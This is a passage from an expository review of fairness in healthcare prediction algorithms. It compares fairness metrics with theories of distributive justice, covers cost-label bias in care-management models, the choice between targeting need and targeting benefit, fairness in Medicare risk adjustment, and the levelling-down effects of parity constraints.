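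- **Equal sensitivity and specificity, with equal allocation.** If the rates differ, this is possible only for a model that flags ill and healthy people equally often, which makes it useless. Even a perfect model fails, because it flags 200 people in group A and 100 in group B.
- **Equal allocation, with equal positive and negative predictive values.** If the rates differ, this is never possible. A group's ill members are those among the flagged plus those among the unflagged, so fixing all three figures fixes the rate of illness too.

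The first of these conflicts became famous through a model that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model rated Black people as high risk substantially more often than white people. Its makers answered that its predictive values were equal across the groups, and the two claims could both be true.

In practice nobody expects exact equality, and the size of the conflict depends on how far apart the groups are. If 11% of group A were ill instead of 20%, the positive predictive values would be 50% and 47%, a difference few doctors would notice. Rajkomar and colleagues think hospitals can usually get close enough to equality on the tests they care about. The results also don't rule out improving the model. If developers raised specificity in group B to about 96%, the model would flag 80 ill people and 40 healthy ones there, and sensitivity and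 positive predictive value would be the same in both groups. But specificity would then be higher in group B, and the model would still fail equal allocation because it would flag 24% of group A and 12% of group B.

### Do the tests fit the theories?

Choosing between tests is harder because not every theory of justice has its own. Kuppler and colleagues looked for links between the theories and the tests and found only two. Equal performance resembles equality of opportunity, which gives people with the same qualifications the same chance whatever their sex or ethnicity. Equal allocation resembles luck egalitarianism because it disregards differences associated with traits people didn't choose. They found no commonly used test for strict equality, desert, priority or sufficiency.

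Kuppler and colleagues think even those two fit badly. A qualification can entitle someone to a job, but it is hard to see what would entitle anyone to fewer mistakes. The model in the example is wrong about 20% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, and equal performance permits this as long as the error rates are the same in both groups being compared. Equal allocation, by contrast, hides differences in need, as in their job centre example. They conclude that passing the usual tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a just system, and attribute the problem to researchers confusing the prediction task with the decision task.

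They prefer to test the prediction itself for equal accuracy, P(D = Y | A = a) = P(D = Y | A = b), and would extend this test to traits such as education that people partly choose. It is a poor test for medicine because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. As on the wards, flagging nobody would look good, because accuracy in group B would rise from 89% to 90%.

Kuppler and colleagues make a second mistake in treating the predictive-value tests as equivalent, for practical purposes, to the tests of sensitivity and specificity. The two-group table shows that they are not equivalent. But neither mistake undermines their main criticism, that equal error rates do not settle who should get care.

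### Writing the theories as constraints

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) try to fill the gap that Kuppler and colleagues found. They break a fairness test into four choices: how to measure the benefit or harm of a decision, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim, and what pattern the benefits should follow.

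The familiar tests of equal allocation and equal sensitivity are special cases of requiring equal average benefit across groups, where a flag is worth 1 to anyone who gets it. If everyone has an equal claim, a group's average benefit is the share of its members who are flagged, so the requirement gives equal allocation. If only ill people have a claim, the average is taken over them, and the requirement gives equal sensitivity. Developers who pick either test have therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a flag is worth the same to everyone they compare.

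Baumann and colleagues give an example in which that assumption fails. A new drug cures a cancer but causes severe side effects in some patients. A cure without side effects scores 0, a year of untreated disease scores −0.4 and a cure with side effects scores −0.8. The drug is therefore worth taking only for patients who are more likely than not to avoid the side effects. If fewer patients in a minority group meet that condition, equal allocation could mean giving the drug to people it will probably harm.

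The usual tests also assume that the right pattern is equality. Baumann and colleagues write out three alternatives. Let E(a) and E(b) be the average benefit to people in each group:

- **Equality:** E(a) = E(b).
- **Maximin,** which is Rawls's difference principle applied to groups: choose the decision rule that makes the lower of E(a) and E(b) as high as possible.
- **Priority:** choose the rule that maximises *k* × (the lower average) + (the higher average), where *k* is greater than 1.
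- **Sufficiency:** E(a) and E(b) must both reach a minimum, *t*.

The example of groups A and B shows how the theories differ. If each ill person the model misses loses one unit of health, and each healthy person it flags loses a tenth of a unit, group A loses 48 units per 1,000 people and group B loses 29. In this example, the hospital could also move staff towards group A, or cut the service back until the two groups' losses were equal.

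| Option | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 48 | 29 | 77 |
| Move staff to group A | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Cut back until level | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Under equality, the last option is best, even though it is worse for both groups. Under maximin, the second option, moving staff, is best because the worse-off group loses 45 instead of 48. Under the priority rule, the present model is best if *k* is below about 3.7, and moving staff is best if *k* is higher. If nobody may lose more than 47, only moving staff is acceptable, but if the limit is 50, all three options are.

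The result also depends on how the hospital measures benefit. The table shows how much health each group loses, and by that measure group A is worse off. The hospital could instead measure how much each group gains from having the model. Group A gains 152 units and group B only 71, so maximin would then favour spending the next hour of staff time on group B. Both scales are reasonable, and a developer who chooses between them largely decides which group to help.

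The priority formula also differs from Parfit's view, which does not depend on comparing people. The formula gives extra weight to every member of the group with the lower average, including the healthy ones. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide differences within a group and that setting the values is hard in practice. They also see no obvious formula for a theory like Nozick's, in which justice depends on how people got what they have.

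Once developers have a formula, they can search for the decision rule that scores best. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, derived the rules that give a decision-maker the best possible trade-off between its own goal and fairness between groups. For a wide range of fairness scores, these rules apply a separate threshold to each group's predicted probabilities, whatever software is used. With some scores, though, the threshold is an upper limit, so the service goes to people with lower probabilities before those with higher ones. For example, a hospital could bring group A's positive predictive value down towards group B's by flagging group A's less likely cases instead of its likelier ones. Doctors would struggle to defend this to patients, and a hospital whose test favours such a rule should probably change the test.

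### Sharing out the errors

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who wrote the 2022 framework with one other person, later criticised replacing "person" with "group" in a theory of justice. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), they point out that most theories concern what individuals get, which group averages can badly misrepresent.

Suppose 50 years of life is enough. In one group of 100 people, 95 live to 51 and five die at 10, so the average is just under 49. In another group, 95 people die at 49 and five live to 90, for an average of 51. A sufficiency constraint on averages rejects the first group, where 95 people have enough, and accepts the second, where only five do. Maximin has a similar fault when applied to groups. If the most desperate patients belong to a group that is doing well on average, a rule that helps the group with the lowest average will not prioritize them.

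Hertweck and colleagues propose "approximate justice" instead. A hospital first chooses a theory and works out what each individual should get under it. No real system will deliver exactly that, so the hospital then checks how far people's actual shares fall short of the ideal and whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Hertweck and colleagues regard this second check as the proper purpose of fairness tests.

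A hospital that accepts the sufficiency view would first check what share of all patients have enough. It would then check whether that share is the same in each group, P(U ≥ *t* | A = a) = P(U ≥ *t* | A = b), where U is what a person ends up with, *t* is the threshold for having enough, and A is the person's group. Both checks are necessary. If 95% of patients have enough but the other 5% all belong to one group, the system passes the first check and fails the second. If only 1% have enough but that share is the same in every group, it fails the first and passes the second. The matching test for maximin is whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%.

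The proposal addresses part of Kuppler and colleagues' complaint, since the chosen theory now determines what counts as an error. Hertweck and colleagues do not specify how to trade the two checks off against each other, which they treat as a moral question. Groups can also end up with equal shortfalls because everyone's shortfall has grown, so they discuss an alternative from Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues in which every group must reach a minimum level. For instance, a health service might require that at least 90% of each group have enough, and allow one group to reach 100%.

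### Scoring AI agents by rival theories

Researchers can score a single allocation by every theory once each theory has a formula. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did this in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* with language models that argued over how to treat eight imaginary hospital patients. The patients differed in illness, age, sex, race and social class, and the hospital's resources included three intensive care beds, two ventilators and 80 hours of nursing a week.

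One agent received documents on an ethical theory to guide it. Its opponent either had no such guidance or was told to favour some demographic groups over clinical need. They debated for three rounds, and then each submitted a final allocation. There were 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent. The debates used the older open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

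All the scores start from the share of a patient's needs that the allocation meets. The utilitarian score multiplies this share by the patient's chance of survival and adds up the results for all patients. The Rawlsian score is the share for the worst-off patient, and the egalitarian score is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The priority score gives extra weight to social disadvantage, so a six-year-old refugee has a weight of 0.952 and a 56-year-old upper-class accident victim has a weight of 0.625.

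The agents often did poorly when judged by the theory they were supposed to follow. Against an unguided opponent, the agent given utilitarian documents scored 5.170 on the utilitarian measure, while the agent given documents on the priority view scored 5.541. The Rawlsian agent left its worst-off patient with 67% of needs met on average, compared with 74% for the priority agent. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards the priority view whatever their instructions.

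That may be so, but the scores are too rough to show it. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount at all, so one hour of nursing scores the same as 20, and an agent can score well by giving everyone a little. The utilitarian score also uses the chance of survival with adequate treatment without subtracting the chance of survival without it, so it does not measure what treatment adds. Chaki and colleagues also report average utilitarian scores above 5, which is too high for their stated method. They say they drew each patient's chance of survival uniformly between 0 and 1, so the score for eight patients should average no more than about 4, however well the agents shared out the beds. They must have used different chances or a different formula from the ones they describe.

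The experiment better supports a simpler point, that giving a model a text about a theory does not make it maximise that theory's score. A hospital that wants a priority rule would do better to write the rule down and compute it.

### Does "bias" already assume a theory?

People may call a model biased if it fails any of these tests. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* objects that the word assumes a theory of justice without stating it. In a purely descriptive sense, a model is biased if it is more accurate for some groups than for others. But people who call a model biased usually mean that someone ought to fix it, stop using it or compensate those it has harmed. Most definitions in the literature support that demand only if inequality is wrong in itself, which many people reasonably deny.

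The paper gives the example of screening for eye damage in people with diabetes. Trained staff catch 90% of serious cases. A new program raises the figure to 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would have to forbid the program, and a moderate one would see something wrong with it even if its benefits justified using it. Someone who holds the priority view could welcome it while still wanting further improvement for the group at 97%. A defender of the sufficiency view would probably consider 97% enough and see nothing to correct.

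If the program caught only 89% of cases in that group, using it on everyone would be unjust under all of these theories, because some patients would get worse care than they already had. The paper would reserve the accusation of bias for cases like this. It argues that when people make demands on others through laws, guidelines or campaigns, they may use only standards that nobody could reasonably reject. A model therefore counts as biased only if it is less accurate for a group, using it is unjust by even the most permissive reasonable theory, and its users have clearly failed in their own responsibilities.

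The last condition matters when the unfairness begins outside the program. In a more complicated version of the case, members of the disadvantaged group make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals to specialists, largely because they cannot afford time off work for screening. The program finds more of their serious cases than before, but their share of referrals drops to 7.1% because it helps everybody else slightly more. According to the paper, one can reasonably deny that a doctor who uses the program does anything wrong, because a diagnostic tool cannot fix insecure work.

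The objection is right that a gap in accuracy is not an injustice without further argument. But the proposed remedy is less neutral than it looks. Whenever reasonable theories disagree, it applies the least demanding one, and patients in the group at 97% could fairly ask why they should have to live by that theory. The remedy also restricts only what people may demand of others. The paper allows a company's chief executive to decide that the company's own model is too biased to release, so developers can still hold themselves to a stricter standard. Anyone can publish the figures 97% and 100% without a theory of justice, and patients cannot argue about the difference until someone does.

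## Should a model predict cost, need or benefit?

Most fairness tests compare a model's predictions with the target its developers chose. If that target is poor, a model can pass and still send care to the wrong people. The best-known example comes from care management, in which nurses and other staff give extra appointments and close attention to people with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so American health systems use predictive models to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such models are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital.

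The researchers had scores and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients. At the hospital, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. For those above the 55th, the primary care doctor saw some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

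Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to show what this meant for access to the programme. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation roughly indicates how large the gap was, but if a hospital chose its sickest patients, Black patients would make up less than 46.5% of those selected. The simulated swaps ran in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the threshold never replaced a healthier one above it. When the researchers trained a model to find the sickest patients, the Black share was 26.7%.

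### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The model predicted each patient's total medical cost for the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, among other data, but not race. Its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

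The trouble was that equally ill patients did not cost the same. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. (Black patients did cost more on average overall, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker.)

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or get time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust also keep Black patients from care. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care offered than those assigned to a white doctor.

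Developers often call the target a label, and label bias is the error that results when the recorded target mismeasures what they care about, and does so more for some groups than others. It can also affect targets other than cost. Coots and colleagues describe the Framingham score, an early heart-risk calculator that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which was more common among Black people. Leaving race out of the inputs does not remove label bias, and neither does predicting the target more accurately, because a perfect prediction of cost would still have ranked Black patients below equally ill white ones.

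Still, there were sensible reasons to predict cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls it "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Insurers already record it, the programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review had judged the accuracy of ten widely used models by how well they predicted cost.

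### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, without using race. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
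|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of chosen patients who were Black. The chosen patients also accounted for less of the hospital's spending as a result, which matters to whoever pays for care.

Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, whereas enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

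The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced its target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. That is impressive for so small a change, but some of it was to be expected because the new target included health, which the comparison also measured.

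Diagnosed illness is also an imperfect measure of need. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the true gap in health may have been wider than 4.8 to 3.8. Coots and colleagues similarly point out that a model that predicts whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes will understate the risk for people with poor access to care. Blood tests given to everyone in a survey avoid most of that error.

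### Are cost-based scores still in use?

Health systems still use cost predictions. Coots and colleagues (2025) describe them as a common way to choose patients for care management. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, typically select the 3% to 5% of members with the highest predicted costs or the highest predicted emergency and hospital use.

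Neither paper gives the market share of models that predict cost alone. Medicaid programmes that predict hospital use have a target closer to Obermeyer's "avoidable cost". The 2019 study named neither the product nor its manufacturer, so outsiders cannot readily check whether hospitals received the repaired version of the original model.

### Do the sickest patients gain most?

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whom the programme helps, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the repaired model relies on the same assumption.

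Evidence that extra support for high-risk patients reduces hospital readmissions is mixed. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* summarises a trial in Camden, New Jersey, of 800 patients with at least two recent hospital admissions and two chronic conditions. Intensive support had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. Fewer than 30% of participants received both a home visit and a prompt doctor's appointment, partly because many had no stable home or telephone. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the data and found fewer readmissions among patients who took part more fully. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports a trial of 840 patients in Singapore in which follow-up care raised satisfaction but did not significantly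 reduce readmissions.

Other trials of care management have found large reductions in hospital use, so the service can work. Sheth and colleagues think the choice of patients may explain some of the difference. An unconscious patient on a ventilator will have very high bills but can do little with a nurse's advice about medicines. Someone who has just started insulin may have much lower bills and benefit far more from that advice.

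### Why benefit is a causal question

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the difference with two possible outcomes for each person. Let Y(0) be the number of hospital stays a patient would have next year without the programme, and Y(1) the number with it. If X is what the records contain about the patient, then:

- **Need** is E[Y(0) | X], the expected number of stays without help.
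- **Benefit** is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected number of stays that help would prevent.

A developer can check a forecast of need by waiting a year and counting the hospital stays of patients who were not in the programme. The developer cannot check the benefit to one person this way, because nobody sees what would have happened if that patient had made the other choice about joining. The developer has to estimate the benefit by comparing similar patients who did and did not join.

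The comparison can mislead. If nurses tended to enrol people who seemed motivated, and nobody recorded that impression, the programme would seem to produce improvements that were due to the patients' motivation. If the hospital enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile, there would be no similar patients outside the programme to compare them with. The comparison is also valid only if enrolling one patient does not affect other patients' outcomes, which may not be true when nurses are overstretched.

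Assigning places at random solves the first two problems, but it sometimes means refusing people who seem to need help most. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) derives compromise rules that favour needier people but keep enough randomness to estimate the programme's average effect. Estimating how the benefit differs between people usually takes much more data.

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials to compare choosing people by risk with choosing them by predicted benefit. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain. Choosing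 by predicted benefit was clearly better only in the trial of class sizes. In the others, the data were too limited to tell.

Sharma and Wilder also simulated a far better model by letting it use information about how people had actually fared. Ranking by benefit then won easily in all five trials, even when they biased the estimates by removing some of the data. This probably exaggerates what a real model could achieve, since people who did well by luck would also appear to have benefited. Still, it suggests that the main obstacle to predicting benefit is a shortage of good data.

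Sheth and colleagues tried the idea in a working programme for Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while another switched to ranking them by how many of these the programme was expected to prevent. All 9,266 patients were in the top 30% for risk. Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third on one list were also in the top third on the other. Those who ranked high for benefit had fewer illnesses, or newer ones, and more problems that a care team could fix, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug.

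The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the 187.5 expected. Halving hospital use by reordering a list would be extraordinary, and there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The health system and the company running the programme chose which clinics would switch, and all but one of the authors work for that company. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Only about 31% of patients took part, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4. That would lower the overall average by about 64, so the remaining 28 or so must have come from patients who never used the service. Something else probably differed between the clinics, although the team found no similar change among lower-risk patients.

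The estimated reductions were 106.1 for white patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 64.7 for Black patients. Sheth and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups, but the margins of error were wide enough that white patients could have benefited much more than the others.

### Which theory goes with which target?

Suppose a programme has one place left and three candidates.

| | Cost next year | Chronic conditions | Hospital stays without the programme | Hospital stays with it |
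|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | $60,000 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eli | $25,000 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Fay | $15,000 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A model that predicts cost puts Dora first. The usual reason is efficiency, because an insurer can save most where it spends most. But a nurse will save very little if Dora's bills come from a drug she will need anyway. An insurer that cares about efficiency should predict savings instead. In *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, DuBard and Jackson (2018) describe a score that does this. They compared the actual costs of 23,455 patients in North Carolina's programme with their expected costs without it, and trained a model on the difference.

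Predicting savings can bring back the original problem, however. Care management often works by getting people to a doctor before a crisis, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that it raises spending on primary care and help at home. If a patient has been going without care, the programme may do a lot of good and still increase the bill, which would count as a failure in a model trained on savings.

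Predicting illness puts Eli first, which fits the idea that care should go to those in greatest need. Egalitarians and defenders of the priority view share that concern for the worse off. But a model that predicted only illness would give Eli the place even if the programme could do nothing for him.

Predicting the treatment effect puts Fay first, because she would avoid 0.8 of a stay and Eli only 0.3. This is the utilitarian choice if every avoided stay is equally valuable. Under the priority view, Eli comes first only if avoiding one of his stays counts at least 2.7 times as much as avoiding one of Fay's.

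Sharma and Wilder calculated similar weights for their five trials. Where they could target benefit accurately, ranking by risk was usually better only if a policymaker gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th. With the models that the real data allowed, ranking by risk did at least as well in two of the five trials without any extra weight. A hospital with an unreliable model of benefit may therefore do better to rank by need, even if its only aim is to maximise total benefit.

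There can also be moral reasons to choose the neediest. Liu and colleagues accept that people may want to help the most vulnerable even when others would gain more, but they think an institution should defend that choice openly instead of assuming it is also the efficient one.

Ranking by benefit can give disadvantaged people lower priority. *Systematic review and critical methodological appraisal of community-based falls prevention economic models* identifies two reasons. A treatment may work less well for them or staff may deliver it less well, and people with a shorter life expectancy have fewer years to gain. The same concern applies to the British liver score, which predicts life-years gained.

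It can also work in their favour. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an analysis of an experiment in Oregon that gave some low-income residents Medicaid. Their blood pressure did not improve significantly on average, but it did improve in one subgroup of people who had previously had little or no health spending. A model that predicted cost from past bills would have ranked them near the bottom. For depression, the largest gains went to older people who were already seriously ill, so the same insurance helped different people depending on the outcome. Inoue adds that if someone at high risk would gain little from one treatment, doctors should look for another that would help.

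### Fair spending targets in Medicare

Cost is harder to replace when a model is used to set payments. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member they cover. A formula adjusts the sum by predicting the member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. When a formula predicts too little spending for some group, insurers have a reason to design plans that discourage those people from enrolling, as Zink and Rose (2020) explain in *Fair regression for health care spending*.

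Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied records of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Under their approximation of the current payment formula, annual payments exceeded the cost of care by $691 for each Black person, $1,088 for each Hispanic person and $1,513 for each Asian or Pacific Islander person. Payments fell $448 short for each American Indian or Alaska Native person. The overpayments are not necessarily unfair, because past spending may have been too low for the patients' needs.

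Reitsma and colleagues estimated how far the formula's payments fell short by fitting a spending model to white patients only. They used it to predict what members of other groups would cost if they had the same access to care as white people of similar age, health and location. The resulting fair spending targets exceeded the formula's payments by $300 to $604 per person per year, depending on the group, with a difference of $518 for Black members.

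They tried two ways of reaching the targets. One adds the same amount for each member of a group and subtracts a little for each white member. The other, called constrained regression, changes how much the formula pays for each diagnosis. Ordinary regression chooses the payments that make the sum of squared errors, Σ(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)², as small as possible, where Yᵢ is a person's actual spending and Ŷᵢ the predicted amount. Constrained regression does the same, but only among formulas that satisfy two conditions:

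- In each group g with a target, average Ŷ − average Y = *t*(g), where *t*(g) is the group's chosen overpayment.
- Across everybody, total Ŷ = total Y, so the budget does not grow.

Both methods reached the targets with almost no loss of accuracy. The current formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the constrained one 12.6%. The formula predicts individual spending so poorly that many versions of it do about equally well, and a government can choose among them for fairness.

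Constrained regression also has the advantage of not basing payments on race. It raises payments for conditions that are more common in the disadvantaged groups, so insurers also receive more for white members who have them. It generally directed more money to members in poorer counties than the flat additions did. The Netherlands already uses the method to make payments fair for people with several chronic illnesses.

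Reitsma and colleagues warn that their targets are probably too low, because the model relies on diagnoses and some groups may go undiagnosed more often. They add that the targets should come from broad consultation, since no statistical method can settle how much extra is fair. The harder problem is that the money goes to insurers, who already receive more for Black and Hispanic members than comparable patients cost in traditional Medicare, yet disparities in access remain. Adding another $518 is unlikely to change that unless Medicare also requires insurers to spend it on those members' care.

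## Does equalising results between groups help the worse-off group?

A health service can close a gap between two groups by doing more for the group that is behind or less for the group that is ahead. Doing less for one group when nobody else gains is called levelling down, and philosophers were debating it long before anyone built fairness tests into software.

### The objection in philosophy

Parfit aimed the levelling-down objection at people who think inequality is bad in itself. In a population where half the people are incurably blind, the inequality would disappear if the other half went blind too. People who hold this view must then say that the change made things better in one respect, which is hard to believe because it was worse for half the people and better for nobody.

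Most egalitarians reply that they care about well-being as well as equality, so they would call the change worse overall. Parfit (2012) found this reply inadequate, because a theory can be right about which outcome is better overall and still be wrong about what counts in an outcome's favour. He thought we should reject theories that make implausible claims of that kind.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion instead. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes and criticises, he says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in some respect than one where everyone is, because it is unfair for some to be worse off through no fault of their own. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* he argues that egalitarians can resist the objection, which assumes that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. That assumption is questionable,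 because people who think it bad for a murderer to live more happily than the victim's family would see something good in the murderer becoming less happy, even if the family gained nothing.

Temkin does not want to blind anyone, so the two sides would probably agree about what to do in a clinic. In practice, though, a developer can level down without meaning to.

### How software levels down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that equalising results routinely harms the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer with lower sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients. A developer can start by flagging more of the Black patients whose scores were uncertain. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, a trade-off most people would accept. Eventually nearly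 all the extra flags are false alarms, so the developer stops before the gap is closed. The only way left to close it is to stop flagging some white patients, which means missing more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

Fairness methods do this because most tests require two figures to be equal without specifying what the figure should be, and the software searches for the most accurate model that passes. Suppose it counts every mistake equally. If it stops flagging a white patient with a 55% risk, its chance of being right about that patient falls from 55% to 45%. If it flags a Black patient with a 20% risk, its chance of being right falls from 80% to 20%. For each ill person whose classification changes, the first change loses an average of about 0.2 correct classifications and the second loses 3. Once the software has flagged the borderline Black patients, it therefore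 loses much less accuracy by removing flags from white patients than by flagging more Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others that, for a well-calibrated model, moving both groups towards each other in this way is the most accurate way to make them equal.

To see whether it happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census income data. They enforced equal allocation, equal sensitivity and equal specificity in turn. Each time, the disadvantaged group's figure rose and the advantaged group's fell. They also describe a study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues on image-recognition software, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering average sensitivity for every group.

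Readers of a technical paper may never notice that equalising results has harmed the worse-off group, because developers usually report only the gap between groups. If a model's sensitivity starts at 90% in one group and 80% in the other, the gap falls to zero whether both groups end at 90% or both end at 75%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the pattern "strict egalitarianism by default". The label is a little unfair, because a method that keeps as much accuracy as parity allows serves a goal besides equality, and because the disadvantaged group did gain in the Fairlearn runs. Their objection that the other group's losses benefited no one is stronger.

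### What parity cost in hospital data

The fullest early test on medical records is by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The records came from 198,644 patients at Stanford, 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston and about 8 million people in an insurer's database. In 25 combinations of database, outcome and trait (race, sex or age), they trained each model to minimise

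prediction error + λ × unfairness,

where unfairness is the difference between groups' scores, either among all patients or among patients with the same outcome. With λ at zero, only accuracy matters. They tried ten higher values, up to 10.

One measure of accuracy was how often a model ranked a patient who was later readmitted above one who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Before any penalty, the Stanford readmission model scored 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients.

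When the penalty targeted differences in scores between groups among patients with the same outcome, which is close to enforcing equal sensitivity, accuracy fell in every group with few exceptions, and it fell further as λ rose. The groups with the worst initial predictions therefore usually ended up with even worse ones. In one run by age, the penalty removed nearly all the difference in scores between age groups but greatly reduced accuracy in each of them. The penalty probably reduced accuracy because the easiest way to give different groups similar scores is to give every patient a similar score.

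The penalty for unequal scores overall, which corresponds to equal allocation, had more varied effects. Sometimes accuracy hardly changed, and for Black patients in the readmission model it rose from 0.66 to 0.69. That gain may be due to chance, because the patients set aside for testing would have included only about 780 Black people, about 45 of whom were readmitted.

Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief based on these experiments, stated that every technical solution to unfairness reduces accuracy. The experiments do not support such a broad claim. Pfohl and colleagues warned that adding a penalty might exaggerate the trade-off compared with other ways of enforcing fairness, and they did not test collecting better data as a remedy.

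Later work mostly confirms the danger but suggests it may be avoidable. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews a 2022 follow-up in which Pfohl's team measured clinical value instead of accuracy. Models with fairness built into their training typically had no more clinical value than ordinary ones, and the team recommended training normally and choosing the thresholds carefully afterwards. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares AI systems on chest X-rays. Several had small gaps between groups only because they performed poorly for everyone. Two older remedies, which give some groups' records more weight or repeat them in the training data, left some gaps wide or noticeably reduced performance. A new method narrowed the gaps while performing about as well as the best existing system, though its inventors ran the comparison.

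Parity rules can also backfire by changing how people around the model behave. After a legal settlement, Meta adjusted its advertising system to show certain adverts to different groups at more similar rates. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that this raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) describes a medical version, so far only in theory. If good accuracy is more expensive to achieve for one group, and doctors earn money by using the AI, a rule requiring equal accuracy can distort doctors' decisions about when to use it and leave the disadvantaged patients worse off.

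### Equal rates of lung cancer screening

These experiments measure how well models predict, and a less accurate model doesn't necessarily make anyone sicker. Coots and colleagues work out who would gain and lose if doctors equalised lung cancer screening. They use risk scores for participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, and the recommended threshold of 2% risk, where the benefits and drawbacks of a scan balance.

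| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People above the 2% threshold | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Threshold needed for equal screening rates | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Cancers missed at the 2% threshold | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
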